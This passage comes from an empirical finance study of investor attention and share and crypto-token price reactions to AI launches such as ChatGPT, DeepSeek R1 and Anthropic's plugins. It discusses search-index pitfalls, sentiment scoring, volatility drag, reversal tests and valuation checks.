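Here s_t is the number of searches for the term on day t, and S_t is the total number of Google searches in the chosen region.

**The index values depend on the period chosen, because the busiest day in it is set to 100.** Suppose a term accounts for 2 in every million searches on Monday and 3 on Tuesday. If the busiest day reaches 10 per million, the index rises from 20 to 30. If the researcher extends the period to include a day with 50 per million, the same rise is from 4 to 6. With a peak of 1,000 per million, both days are close to zero. This is a particular problem for "ChatGPT", because early searches were few compared with later ones. Taking logarithms removes the effect of the scale but cannot restore detail lost to rounding.

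A term's search index also depends on how many other searches people make. If total searches fall by 20% on a holiday and searches for "AI" stay the same, the index for "AI" rises by 25%. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks removes regular weekly patterns, but not the effect of holidays.

Google calculates its search index from a random subset of searches, so two downloads of the same series can differ. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) found that repeated downloads usually had a correlation above 0.97. Daily changes are less reliable. If the true series has a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, a correlation of 0.97 between downloads implies a correlation of only about 0.76 between their daily changes. Averaging several downloads reduces the noise.

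Google returns a zero when too few people search for a term. Da and colleagues got zeros for 44% of their weekly observations, and the share would probably be higher for small AI tokens.

### Ambiguous terms and days without trading

Most studies of shares track searches for ticker symbols, because someone who searches for a company's name may only want to shop there. Some tickers are ambiguous too. Caterpillar's is CAT, and C3.ai's is AI, so a search index for C3.ai's ticker would mostly measure general interest in artificial intelligence.

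deHaan and colleagues measured the problem with data on 2.7 billion website visits that followed searches for the tickers of S&P 500 companies. In 69% of cases the person went on to a site unrelated to investing. Adding the word "stock" to the ticker reduced this to 20%. For Caterpillar, the proportion of searches by investors rose from 6% to 83%.

These errors can hide real findings, and they can also produce false ones because ticker searches contain less noise for large companies. In one simulation, deHaan and colleagues doubled the number of investor searches for every company on a random day. The index still showed a significantly greater increase for large companies in 71% of trials. A researcher could easily conclude that an AI launch had drawn investors to large technology companies in particular.

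The timing of searches also matters. Nvidia's shares crashed on Monday 27 January 2025, and between the market's close on Friday and its close that Monday there was one trading day but three days of searches. Leaving out the weekend would discard much of the time investors had to read about DeepSeek. Averaging Saturday, Sunday and Monday would keep the weekend but include searches made after Monday's close, which cannot have caused the crash and may well have been a response to it. A safer test of whether attention moved prices would use only searches up to Sunday night.

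Crypto assets trade every day, so their prices have no weekend gap. The researcher still has to check that the price and search data start the day at the same hour.

### Searches, retail orders and share prices

Da and colleagues compared weekly searches with returns for 3,606 US shares from January 2004 to June 2008. They defined abnormal search volume as the log of a week's search index minus the log of the index's median over the previous eight weeks.

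*In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2011) used monthly reports on orders that came mainly from individual investors to find out who was searching. A 1% rise in searches was associated with an increase of about 0.1% in these orders overall. At Madoff Securities, which paid brokers to send it their customers' orders and probably attracted less informed investors, the increase was 0.26%. This is good evidence that searches track retail trading. However, Desagre and D'Hondt (2019), in *Googlization and retail investors' trading activity*, found that the link was no stronger for purchases than for sales. If searches lead to as much selling as buying, they should not push prices up.

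In the US data, when abnormal searches were one standard deviation higher, a share gained an extra 18.7 basis points in the following week and 14.9 in the week after. It then lost 28.9 basis points between weeks 5 and 52, which would undo most of the gain, but the evidence for this reversal is weak, with a t-statistic of 1.69. The initial gain appeared only among the smaller half of the companies.

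To check whether people searched for a company because it had a promising new product, Da and colleagues added searches for each company's main product. If product news explained the result, these searches should have predicted gains even better than ticker searches did. Product searches instead predicted a slight fall of 2.5 basis points, and ticker searches still predicted a rise.

### What professional investors read

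*It Depends on Where You Search* (Ben-Rephael, Da and Israelsen, 2016) uses Bloomberg's records of what its terminal users read to measure the attention of institutions, such as banks and investment funds. About 80% of these users work in finance, and a terminal costs more than $20,000 a year.

Bloomberg gives 10 points each time a user searches for news about a company and 1 point each time a user opens an article about it. Every hour, it compares the average hourly count over the last eight hours with the hourly counts from the previous 30 days. The score is 0 if the average falls within the lowest 80% of those counts, and 4 if it is above 96% of them. The day's score is the highest of its hourly scores. Ben-Rephael and colleagues counted a 3 or 4 as a spike in attention.

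Institutions and individuals paid attention to different things. The Bloomberg measure and Google searches explained less than 2% of each other's variation. Bloomberg readership spiked on 62% of earnings announcement days, while Google searches spiked on only 17%. Institutional attention tended to come before retail attention.

When institutions noticed an earnings announcement, the share price moved more on the day and hardly drifted afterwards, but when they did not, it kept drifting in the direction of its first move. Retail attention made no such difference. A spike in Bloomberg readership after an AI launch would therefore suggest that the price absorbed the news quickly, while a spike in Google searches alone would be a reason to look for a reversal.

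The score is less useful during a long boom. If professionals read heavily about AI companies for a month, that becomes the new baseline and the score drops. The score is also capped at 4, so an unusually busy afternoon can score the same as the crash of January 2025.

### News counts and social media

News counts are easy to collect, but an article may go unread, and small companies rarely make the news. Barber and Odean found that on an average day, 91% of companies had no story on the Dow Jones newswire. A press release copied by 50 websites can also count as 50 stories.

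People who post about an AI model on social media are at least interested enough to write about it. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* tracked mentions of five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. Mentions of DeepSeek reached the highest peak, when R1 was released, then fell to a low level with no comparable revival. Google's Gemini 3 produced only a modest rise. Posts about Claude increased in early 2026, before either of the two Claude events in the study, and stayed high.

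Other spikes came from scandals, including a dispute over military use of Claude. A researcher who counts posts without reading them could mistake outrage for enthusiasm. The study also drew its users from communities of artists, academics and AI specialists, and did not compare their posts with asset prices, so it is better evidence of when those groups noticed a model than of what investors did.

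### Scoring the tone of the news

News tone indicates whether the attention a share receives is positive or negative, which search volume alone does not show. The two measures are nearly unrelated in practice. In Da and colleagues' data, the correlation between searches for a share and the proportion of negative words in its news was about 0.02.

In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, Tetlock (2007) studied a daily *Wall Street Journal* column that explained the previous day's trading. A computer program counted the column's words in 77 categories for almost 4,000 trading days from 1984 to 1999. Tetlock combined the categories into one measure of pessimism, which mainly reflected words expressing negativity and weakness.

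When pessimism was one standard deviation higher, the Dow Jones index of large US companies returned 8.1 basis points less the next day. It regained 6.8 basis points over the following four trading days. If the column had contained new information about profits, prices should have stayed down. The recovery suggests that pessimism had pushed prices too low for a few days. The column also became more pessimistic after the market fell, so Tetlock controlled for returns on the previous five days.

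Lachana and Schröder (2025) found a similar pattern when they used a list of financial words to score the tone of market articles on the investment website Seeking Alpha. Tone was related to short-term market returns, but the relationship soon faded.

Word lists need little computing power, and anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result. But they ignore context. General lists often count "tax" and "liability" as negative, although both are routine in company reports. A list also gives a headline the same score for every company, even though "New AI tool reviews contracts in minutes" is good news for a law firm that wants to cut costs and bad news for a company that sells legal software.

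A researcher can ask a language model what a headline means for a particular company. The model can also handle negation and sarcasm. But its answer may change with the wording of the question or the version of the model, so the researcher should save the exact question and use a fixed copy of the model.

A more serious problem is that a model trained after an event may score old headlines using information about what happened next. Suppose a researcher asks such a model whether Anthropic's release of a legal plugin on 30 January 2026 was bad for Thomson Reuters. If the training data include reports that the shares fell 16% a few days later, the model may rate the headline very negative because of those reports, and the score will seem to have predicted the fall.

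Even a little of this hindsight can produce an impressive result. Suppose the headlines contain no useful information, so a model without hindsight guesses the direction of the next day's return correctly half the time. If the model remembers the outcome for 10% of the headlines, it will be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of cases, which would probably make an investor a lot of money if they could really do it every day.

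The best protection is a model whose training data end before the first headline. Tetlock followed the same principle by setting each year's word weights from the previous year's columns. For ChatGPT's release, this would mean using a much weaker model from 2022 or earlier. Removing names and dates helps, but a model may still recognise a famous event, and it can no longer use background knowledge about the company. For future launches, researchers can avoid the problem by saving a model now and using it to score headlines as they appear.

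### Did retail investors drive the AI token rally?

Saggu and Ante used attention proxies to explain why AI tokens rose so much after ChatGPT's release. They related the returns of AI tokens and other tokens to the change in Google searches on the same day, with separate coefficients for the periods before and after the launch. These are their estimates for AI tokens, with standard errors in brackets:

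| Tokens | Search term | Before launch | After launch | p-value of the difference | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (narrow list) | "AI" | −0.04 (0.06) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.03 | 2% |
| 16 (narrow list) | "Artificial Intelligence" | −0.03 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.05 | 2% |
| 16 (narrow list) | "ChatGPT" | −0.01 (0.20) | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.53 | 9% |
| 86 (broad list) | "AI" | −0.02 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.09 | 3% |
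| 86 (broad list) | "ChatGPT" | −0.01 (0.08) | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.79 | 2% |

If search volume is measured in logarithms, a coefficient of 0.09 means that a 10% rise in searches for "AI" was associated with a return about 0.9 percentage points higher. The last column gives the variation explained by the whole regression, including the control tokens.

Saggu and Ante also built an index of newswire stories on Eikon, a data service for professional investors. Its coefficients for the narrow list were only about 0.01. Saggu and Ante concluded that retail investors had driven most of the demand.

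The size of the coefficients doesn't support that conclusion, because the two proxies have different units. The newswire index runs from 0 to 100 and combines the number of stories with their tone. If it typically moves by 10 points a day, a coefficient of 0.01 implies a return of 10 percentage points. If searches typically change by 20%, a coefficient of 0.11 implies about 2 points. Saggu and Ante do not report how much either proxy usually moved. The share of variation explained is a fairer comparison, and it favours searches, because the newswire regressions explained almost none. But the index measures what journalists published, not what institutions read, so it could miss institutional attention entirely.

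A same-day correlation is also weak evidence of cause. Rising prices attract searches, as *The Influence of Market Dynamics on Retail Investor Attention* (Symons-Hicks, 2023) found for large UK companies. This seems a minor problem for small AI tokens, because they had far too few owners to affect worldwide searches for "ChatGPT". News that affects both searches and prices is a more likely problem. A report that Microsoft would add ChatGPT to its search engine could lead students to search for the chatbot and professional traders to buy AI tokens on the same day.

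The before-and-after comparison is weakest for "ChatGPT". Hardly anyone can have searched for the name before the product existed, so the earlier estimate is very imprecise. The later value of 0.11 is well inside its 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.38. The two general terms provide better evidence of a change. On the broad list, however, searches for "AI" had a slightly larger coefficient for ordinary tokens (0.03) than for AI tokens (0.02), which attention to AI would not explain.

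The results also show signs of errors. The pre-launch estimates for "ChatGPT" are identical for Google searches and newswires, down to the standard errors. Two such different series should not give the same numbers, and there can have been few if any stories about ChatGPT before the launch.

The regression's constant is also odd. For the broad list it is −0.12, which would mean a loss of about 11% on a day when searches did not change, yet both AI tokens and controls rose slightly on an average day. The outcome may again have been the cumulative return since October, which would fit a negative constant because crypto prices fell sharply in November. In that case the regression links daily changes in searches to cumulative returns, and the link may only reflect that both were larger in January than in early December.

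Retail investors probably did drive the rally, but other evidence supports this more convincingly. Some of these tokens may have traded as little as $20,000 a day, too little for a large fund to buy in any quantity. Saggu and Ante also cite a JP Morgan survey in which 72% of institutional traders had no plans to trade crypto assets.

### A better test of attention

A better design would ask whether searches predict later returns. For AI tokens, a researcher could estimate:

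d_t = α + Σ γ_k × A_(t−k) + Σ φ_k × P_(t−k) + Σ θ_k × d_(t−k) + ε_t

Here d_t is the average return of AI tokens on day t minus that of the controls. A is the abnormal volume of searches likely to come from investors, such as "AI crypto", and P is the abnormal volume for a placebo term. Each sum runs over the previous five days (k = 1 to 5). A second regression with A_t on the left would show whether price rises lead to searches.

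The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Returns soon after searches rise | Returns later | Searches after prices rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pushes up prices | Higher | Lower, undoing the gain | May rise |
| Investors absorb real news slowly | Higher | No reversal | May rise |
| Price rises cause searches | No change | No change | Rise |

"ChatGPT login" would be a useful placebo term because people search for it when they want to use the chatbot. Product searches serve the same purpose in Da and colleagues' study. If "AI crypto" predicts returns and "ChatGPT login" does not, investor attention becomes a more likely explanation than the product's popularity. "World Cup" would be a simpler check. Searches for it rose sharply in late 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, so they should not predict AI token returns.

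The regression covers only five days of searches. Most of the recovery that Tetlock found happened within five days, but the reversal in Da and colleagues' data took up to a year. Small tokens' prices may take months to reverse, so a separate estimate should cover a longer period. Attention could still explain a gain that doesn't reverse, since the gains from the dotcom name changes lasted.

One launch provides too little data for this test. If the daily gap between AI tokens and controls has a standard deviation of 5%, the standard error over the 63 days from ChatGPT's release to the end of January is about 5%/√63, or 0.6 percentage points. The test could reliably detect only effects well above 1.3 points a day for each standard deviation of searches. Da and colleagues found a gain of 0.19 points over a week for US shares. A researcher would need to combine many launches, using the same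 search terms and rules for each.

Records of what individual investors looked at would be even more informative. *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a Chinese investment platform's records of every page that more than 13,000 investors viewed in the week before each trade. Similar data from a crypto exchange would show whether the people who bought AI tokens in December 2022 were new customers, and whether they had looked at anything else before buying.

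## Following prices after the launch: persistence or reversal

Suppose a launch lifts a share from $100 to $110. If people bought it only because the launch caught their attention, the price should drift back towards $100 as their interest fades. If they correctly judged that the company was worth 10% more, the price should stay near $110 until other news arrives. If the company is really worth $115 and investors are slow to work that out, the price should keep rising. The directions reverse for a sell-off, so a price that fell in a panic should rebound.

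To test these predictions, the researcher keeps calculating abnormal returns after the event window closes. The follow-up should start on the next trading day and have a length chosen in advance. Starting it at the highest price makes almost any volatile asset look like a burst bubble. For example, the daily returns of AI tokens in Saggu and Ante's data had a standard deviation of 9.2%. A token with swings of that size and no trend would typically end a year about 70% below that year's peak.

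### Why a reversal does not settle the question

A price inflated by hype may stay high for years, because few investors can bet against a small token or a scarce share. A company can also turn hype into real value by selling shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $1 each, and excitement about AI lifts the price to $3. If it sells 50 million new shares at $3, it has $150 million in cash on top of a business worth $100 million. When the excitement ends, each of the 150 million shares is worth about $1.67. The original shareholders keep a third of their $2 gain, at the expense of the investors who bought the new shares.

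A price can also fall back without any hype. Investors may reasonably expect a new product to win large customers, and then a competitor releases a better one a month later. The launch may also have lowered the discount rate. If investors start to accept a return of 7% a year instead of 8%, the price jumps at once and later returns are one percentage point lower each year. Over ten years, that could look like a slow reversal.

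Averaging over many launches helps, because reasonable forecasts should be too low about as often as they are too high. If prices fall back on average after many unrelated launches, that is much better evidence of hype than one disappointing share, because investors could have predicted the pattern. But launches in the same boom are related, since one crash can undo the gains from all of them.

### Compounding and volatility drag

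Studies of long periods often use the buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR), which shows what an investor who held the asset would have gained or lost relative to the benchmark. However, compounding penalises volatility. If an asset has an average daily return of μ and a standard deviation of σ, its log price typically grows by about this much a day:

daily growth = μ − σ²/2

The second term is the volatility drag. With daily standard deviations of 9.2% for AI tokens and 4.5% for Saggu and Ante's 15 large control tokens, the difference in drag over 60 days is:

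60 × (0.092² − 0.045²) / 2 = 0.193

If both groups had an average daily return of zero, the typical AI token would lose 22% and the typical control token 6%, a difference of about 19 log points. A researcher could report this as a reversal of about 16 percentage points when there was none.

Volatility drag lowers the typical token's return but not the average over all possible outcomes. A few tokens that multiply in value make up for the many that lose, but a sample of 16 may well contain none of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu add that the buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) depends on the number of assets in the benchmark, because a large portfolio fluctuates less than a small one and so has less drag.

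Adding up daily returns, as in a cumulative abnormal return, avoids the drag but can create the opposite error when few people trade. Suppose buyers of a token pay $1.10, sellers receive $1.00, and the last trade of the day alternates between the two. The daily returns then alternate between +10% and −9.1%, and over 60 days they add up to a gain of 27%, although the token's value never changed. For small tokens, reporting both measures is worthwhile, as is using controls that were about as volatile before the launch.

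### Calendar-time portfolios

If a study follows 30 launches for a year each, many of the follow-up periods overlap, and one bad month for AI shares appears in all of them. A calendar-time portfolio deals with this by combining the companies into a single series of returns:

1. At the start of each month, the portfolio holds every company that had an event in the previous 12 months, such as announcing an AI product.
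2. The researcher records the portfolio's return for that month, then drops companies whose 12 months are over and adds new ones.
3. A regression compares the monthly returns with those of the market:

   R_p − R_f = α + β × (R_m − R_f) + ε

Here R_p is the portfolio's return, R_m the market's, and R_f the interest rate on safe assets. The constant α is the average abnormal return per month, and a negative α after a price jump suggests a reversal. If the companies tend to fall together, the portfolio's return varies more, which raises the standard error of α, so the standard error already accounts for their correlation. *The impact of name changes on company value* (Mase, 2009) uses an ordinary event study for the days around UK companies' name changes and the calendar-time method for the long run.

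The method isn't very precise. If the unexplained part of the portfolio's return has a standard deviation of 6% a month, three years of data give α a standard error of 1% a month. Only a reversal of at least about 2% a month, or 24% a year, would be statistically distinguishable from zero. The regression also gives every month the same weight, whether the portfolio holds three companies or 60. If companies rush to announce AI plans at the height of a boom, and those announcements reverse the most, the method will understate the reversal. For a single launch it has little advantage, because every company enters and leaves the portfolio on the same day.

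An error in β also adds up over time instead of averaging out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu calculate that if the market earns 6% a year more than safe assets, overestimating β by 0.1 creates a false loss of 1.8% over three years. For comparison, one study they cite estimated the three-year effect of mergers on the buyers at −4%.

### How little one share can show

If the part of a share's return that the market does not explain has a standard deviation of 3% a day, its standard deviation over 250 trading days is 3% × √250, or about 47%. A 10% reversal would be about a fifth of that, so nobody could tell it from chance by following one share for a year.

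With 90 such shares and independent returns, the standard error would drop to 5%, just enough to detect a 10% reversal. But if the returns of each pair of shares have a correlation of only 0.04, adding more shares can't reduce the standard error below about 9.5%. A yearlong follow-up therefore needs launches from several periods. A quick reversal is much easier to detect because, over 30 trading days, the standard deviation for one share is about 16% and the lower limit on the standard error for a large group is about 3%.

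### Keeping failed assets in the sample

Failed companies and tokens disappear from price databases, and a follow-up that leaves them out will overstate average returns. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) compared two snapshots of the market for tokens linked to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. Of the 275 tokens with a market value in the first snapshot, only 195 still traded in the second. If those 195 had gained 20% on average and the other 80 had lost everything, the average for all 275 would be a loss of about 15%.

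A price series can end for reasons other than failure. In 2024, SingularityNET's token merged into Fetch.ai's, and holders received about 0.43 of the combined token for each old one. The researcher should convert the old token at that rate and continue the series. After a takeover, the final return should use the price shareholders received. When an exchange removes a failing company, the final return should use the price at which the shares then traded elsewhere, or zero if nobody would buy them.

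Share prices also need adjusting when a company combines its shares. BuzzFeed combined every four shares into one in May 2024, so without an adjustment its price would seem to have quadrupled.

### Dotcom names, blockchain announcements and EntreMed

Earlier booms offer larger samples and longer price histories than AI launches do. The best-known lasting gain is the 74% that Cooper and colleagues found around dotcom name changes. Mase notes that US research had found little effect from name changes in general, so the internet link seems to have mattered. But the companies changed their names in 1998 and 1999, before internet shares crashed, so the study doesn't show that the gain lasted beyond the boom.

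The blockchain boom of 2017 produced more reversals. *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, by Stephanie Cheng and colleagues, studied US companies' first mentions of blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in an 8-K. Companies use this form to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), reports that they found 8-Ks that mentioned blockchain from 224 companies, 736 in total, and had enough data on 82 of the companies. They classed a company as "speculative" if the form showed no track record or serious commitment, and as "existing" otherwise.

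Shares in the speculative companies jumped in the seven days around the disclosure, then lost most of the gain within 30 days. The existing companies' shares hardly reacted, probably because investors already knew about their projects. Reactions were stronger when Bitcoin had been rising. This design is more convincing than a list of famous failures because the researchers sorted companies by their disclosures, not by how their shares did later.

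Autore, Clarke and Jiang, in *Blockchain speculation or value creation?* (2021), studied companies that announced investments in blockchain. Their shares rose by close to 13% on average, then fell back over the next three months. CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements* gives detailed results from a 2019 draft, which covered 207 companies and put the first jump at 15%. These are the average BHARs, both measured from five trading days before the announcement:

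| Companies | To 5 days after | To 65 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Investment at an advanced stage | 32% | 18% |
| Investment at a preliminary stage | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Covered by major media | 31% | 5.1% |
| Not covered by major media | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| After a strong month for Bitcoin | 37% | 6.0% |
| After a weak month for Bitcoin | 0.8% | 3.5% |

Announcements with media coverage initially had a 23-point lead over those without it, but after three months the two groups were almost level. The gap between announcements made after strong and weak months for Bitcoin also nearly closed. Attention buying would produce this pattern. However, advanced projects kept a 17-point lead over preliminary ones, so investors seem to have responded partly to substance.

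Even the advanced group lost 14 points, although the published abstract reports "little or no reversal" for credible investments. The published category also includes investments that companies confirmed in later financial statements. Investors could not have known that at the time, and companies that carried out their plans would probably do better. The groups are small, and with so many comparisons, a few large gaps could be due to chance.

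Later news may have caused part of the reversal. Bitcoin peaked in December 2017 and then crashed, and both studies found that shares in companies with blockchain plans moved with it. The draft used five benchmarks, including funds of technology and financial shares, but none contained Bitcoin, so a fall caused by the Bitcoin crash would count as a reversal of the announcement gain. Adding Bitcoin's return to the model would help separate the effect of the crash from a true reversal.

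The choice of starting price strongly affects how much of a jump appears to last. In May 1998, EntreMed's shares rose from about $12 to $52 in one day after a newspaper article on its cancer research. They had opened at $85 that morning, and they closed above $30 throughout the next three weeks. Anyone who bought at the opening lost heavily, but the shares kept at least 45% of their close-to-close gain. In November 1998 they fell 24% in a day, to about $25, after a report that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results. That drop was a response to new information, and the price was still twice its level before the article.

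In all three booms, a loose connection to a popular theme was enough to move prices. In the blockchain and EntreMed cases, the price then fell well below its first peak but stayed above its starting point for weeks or months. Speculative blockchain companies lost most of their gains within a month, while the dotcom gains lasted as long as the study followed them. Companies that had joined a theme tended to rise and fall with it afterwards, so how long the gain from a single announcement lasted depended heavily on when the boom ended.

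### AI tokens after January 2023

Fetch.ai's token began 2023 at about $0.09 and reached about $3.50 in March 2024, more than a year after Saggu and Ante's data end. It then lost most of that value, and *Web3 x AI Agents* found that the combined token, now called the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, kept only a fraction of its former market value. A follow-up study ending in March 2024 would show a huge further gain, while one ending later would show much less. Neither could isolate the effect of ChatGPT's release, because crypto in general also boomed in 2024.

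The total value of AI tokens is also a poor guide to early buyers' returns, because it includes tokens that did not exist in January 2023 and can grow even if every early buyer loses money. The total was $25 billion around September 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *AI Tokens Lead for a Second Day as Crypto Stalls*. The number of agent tokens in *Web3 x AI Agents* rose from 275 to 979 between the snapshots. Ten of them held 58% of the total value, while 39% were worth less than $100,000 each. An average across these tokens therefore mostly reflects those ten if it is weighted by value, or tokens that hardly anyone trades if it is not.

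*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) studied tokens linked to AI agents that invest in crypto. The tokens peaked at about the same time and then fell 93% on average, and early buyers profited at the expense of later ones. The study compares this with pump-and-dump schemes, in which organisers push up a price and sell to latecomers, but attributes the rise to excitement about AI rather than coordination. Measuring the fall from the peak exaggerates the case for hype, but 93% is well beyond the roughly 70% fall that volatility alone would typically produce in a year.

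Most agent tokens are newer than the ChatGPT rally, so their collapse is not a reversal of it. A proper follow-up would track the ten tokens that Ante and Demir selected from CoinGecko's December 2022 list, through any merger or failure. It would compare them with other small tokens, since most of those also rose and fell with the crypto market.

### Four shares from the rally of early 2023

The shares that led the first AI rally went in very different directions. These are their approximate prices at the end of each year, with BuzzFeed's adjusted to its old number of shares:

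| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3.ai | $11.20 | $28.70 | $34.40 |
| SoundHound | $1.80 | $2.10 | $19.80 |
| BigBear.ai | $0.70 | $2.10 | $4.50 |
| BuzzFeed | $0.70 | $0.25 | $0.70 |

BuzzFeed fits the attention account best. Its shares more than doubled to about $2.10 on the day of the OpenAI news, but by the end of the year they had lost that gain and most of their value from before the news. SoundHound gave up most of its early gains in 2023, then rose more than ninefold in 2024. Later news explains part of that rise, since the shares jumped in February when Nvidia disclosed a stake.

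C3.ai would have passed a test of persistence for two years, since its price was still three times its starting level at the end of 2024. But by 16 October 2026 it was down to $11.31, and on 3 December it traded at about $7.72, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai Drops 11.7% After Filing Q2 2027 Earnings With the SEC* (2026). By then the stock had lost its entire gain and nearly a third of its pre-rally price.

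The latest fall in C3.ai's share price came the day after the company reported its quarterly results and told investors that its application builder, C3 Code, was now its only product. The fall reflects the company's performance since 2023, not fading interest in ChatGPT. The price path cannot show whether investors should have foreseen that performance in January 2023.

C3.ai also shows how hard a BHAR can be to interpret over several years. From the end of 2022 to early December 2026, the Nasdaq 100 gained about 153%, while C3.ai lost 31%. Its BHAR is therefore −184%, although an investor in the stock can't lose more than 100%. The ratio of final values is easier to interpret. An investor in C3.ai ended with about 27 cents for every dollar held by someone who had put the same amount in the index.

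Long-run averages are just as hard to interpret, because one winner can dominate them. According to 24/7 Wall St., $10,000 invested in the software company Palantir grew to $113,804 in the three years to October 2026, while the same amount in C3.ai shrank to $4,471. The combined investment gained 491%, even though C3.ai lost more than half its value. Researchers should report the median as well as the mean.

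### Nvidia after January 2025

Nvidia's stock closed at about $143 on 24 January 2025 and $118 on 27 January, the day of the DeepSeek crash. It rose nearly 9% the next day, and by 20 February it was back to about $140, recovering roughly 90% of the loss. In early April, after the US government announced broad new tariffs, it closed below $95. It returned to its pre-crash price in June, and in October the company's market value passed $5 trillion.

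A four-week follow-up would show an almost complete reversal, and a ten-week follow-up would show a further fall of about 20%. The shorter one is better evidence because the longer one includes the effect of the tariffs, which had nothing to do with R1. But even the four-week reversal doesn't prove that investors had panicked. In early February, Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in their spending on AI infrastructure, which was good news for Nvidia. Part of the recovery may have been a response to that news, and the rest a correction of the first reaction. The rise on 28 January is the clearest sign of a correction because it came before those announcements, though one-day rebounds are also common after a crash.

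### Software shares after February 2026

The software sell-off has lasted much longer. The rebound after Anthropic's partnership announcement on 24 February did not make up the losses, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. By 22 June, Salesforce shares were at about $152, down 43% since the start of the year, and the insurance software company Guidewire was down 45%, as reported in StockStory's *nCino, JFrog, and Guidewire Software Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026).

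New information kept arriving during the further decline, so it need not mean that investors were slow to accept what AI agents could do to software companies. On 20 February Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and shares in security companies fell. In June it released Claude Fable 5. Shares in the consulting company Accenture then fell nearly 20% in a day after it cut its growth forecast and said that AI was reducing demand for its services. Prices that fall at each new piece of bad news are not drifting in response to old news, even if every piece supports the same story.

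Some of the loss later disappeared. Salesforce closed at $194.20 on 17 November, 28% above its June price but still down about 27% for the year, by 24/7 Wall St.'s figures. It had fallen 9.6% that day, so measuring one day earlier would give a loss of only about 20%. ServiceNow fell 6.8% on the same day, almost exactly as much as it had on 3 February. Guidewire's shares had moved by more than 5% in a day 28 times in the year to June, StockStory reports. Because so many later moves were as large as the first one, we can learn very little from the November price about whether the reaction to the Cowork plugins was right.

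Comparing the share prices of similar companies would be more informative than following any one of them, because later news about software in general should affect legal publishers as well as Salesforce and ServiceNow. The publishers fell much further on 3 February. If they had caught up within a few weeks without good news of their own, that would suggest investors had overestimated the threat from the legal plugin.

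## Checking a price move against fundamentals

Later share prices reflect too much other news to show whether investors overreacted to a launch. Researchers can check more directly by working out what a price move implies about a company's future cash flows, then comparing that with what the company goes on to earn.

### What Nvidia's fall implied

The constant-growth formula for a share price also works for a whole company:

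V = C / (r − g)

Here C is the cash that shareholders expect next year, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value on 27 January 2025. Suppose r is 9% and g is 4%, a gap of 5 percentage points. The loss then corresponds to a $29.5 billion drop in next year's expected cash (0.05 × $590 billion), with the shortfall growing by 4% a year forever.

The 17% fall also follows if next year's cash stays the same and the gap widens from 5 points to 5/0.83, or about 6. Several other changes in investors' beliefs would produce the same fall:

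| What investors may have concluded | Change needed for a fall of about 17% |
|---|---|
| Less cash for ever | $29.5 billion less next year, with the shortfall growing by 4% a year |
| Less cash for ten years only | $92 billion less a year |
| Less cash for five years only | $152 billion less a year |
| Slower growth for ever | 3% a year instead of 4% |
| More risk | A discount rate of 10% instead of 9% |
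| A possible collapse in chip demand | A 34% chance that Nvidia was worth only half as much |

The five-year explanation is implausible. Even in late 2025, after months of rapid growth, Nvidia was earning about $128 billion a year, so it could not have lost $152 billion a year. Expecting a temporary dip in orders would not have led investors to cut the price by 17%. Investors must have changed their minds about the distant future or about the risk.

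The constant-growth formula is crude for a company like Nvidia. Its shares fell 17%, a loss of $590 billion, so it had been worth about $3.5 trillion. With a 5-point gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, the formula justifies that value only if Nvidia generates $174 billion in cash the next year, about a third more than its entire annual revenue at the time. Investors must therefore have expected several years of much faster growth first. If they thought cheap models would reduce chip demand only after five years, the cash shortfall in the sixth year would have to be about $45 billion to explain the fall.

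For a young company, calculating the growth needed to justify its price is more useful. At its peak, the Chinese developer Zhipu was worth over $127 billion on annual revenue of $106 million. Suppose it pays out nothing for ten years, then turns 30% of its revenue into cash and grows by 4% a year. To justify its peak value at a discount rate of 9%, it would need revenue of about $50 billion in the eleventh year, which means growing by 75% a year until then. After a 35% fall from that peak, like the one after Kimi K3, the required growth is still 68% a year, so a modest change in a very optimistic forecast is enough to explain a large fall in price.

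### Why prices alone cannot choose

Each row of the table produces the same fall, so no amount of data on Nvidia's share price can show which one is right.

Other prices can rule out some explanations. If the discount rate had risen by a full point for every company, an index with the same 5-point gap would also have lost 17%, but the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. Investors might still have demanded a higher return on chip shares alone, because cheap models made chipmakers' future less certain. Government bond yields, which Andrews and Farboodi studied, don't measure that kind of extra return.

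Analysts' forecasts help estimate the cash flows, though analysts sometimes revise them because the share price has moved. Option prices could help test the last explanation in the table. If investors saw a one-in-three chance of a collapse, options that pay out when Nvidia's shares fall very far should have become much more expensive.

### AI use and chip demand after DeepSeek R1

The fear in January 2025 was that cheaper models would need fewer chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares this with what happened next, using data from the model marketplace OpenRouter:

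| Week beginning | Tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Total use on OpenRouter rose more than a hundredfold in 18 months. The four American developers lost market share there, but their volume still grew nearly 40-fold. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use and was gaining customers during this time, so total AI use must have grown more slowly.

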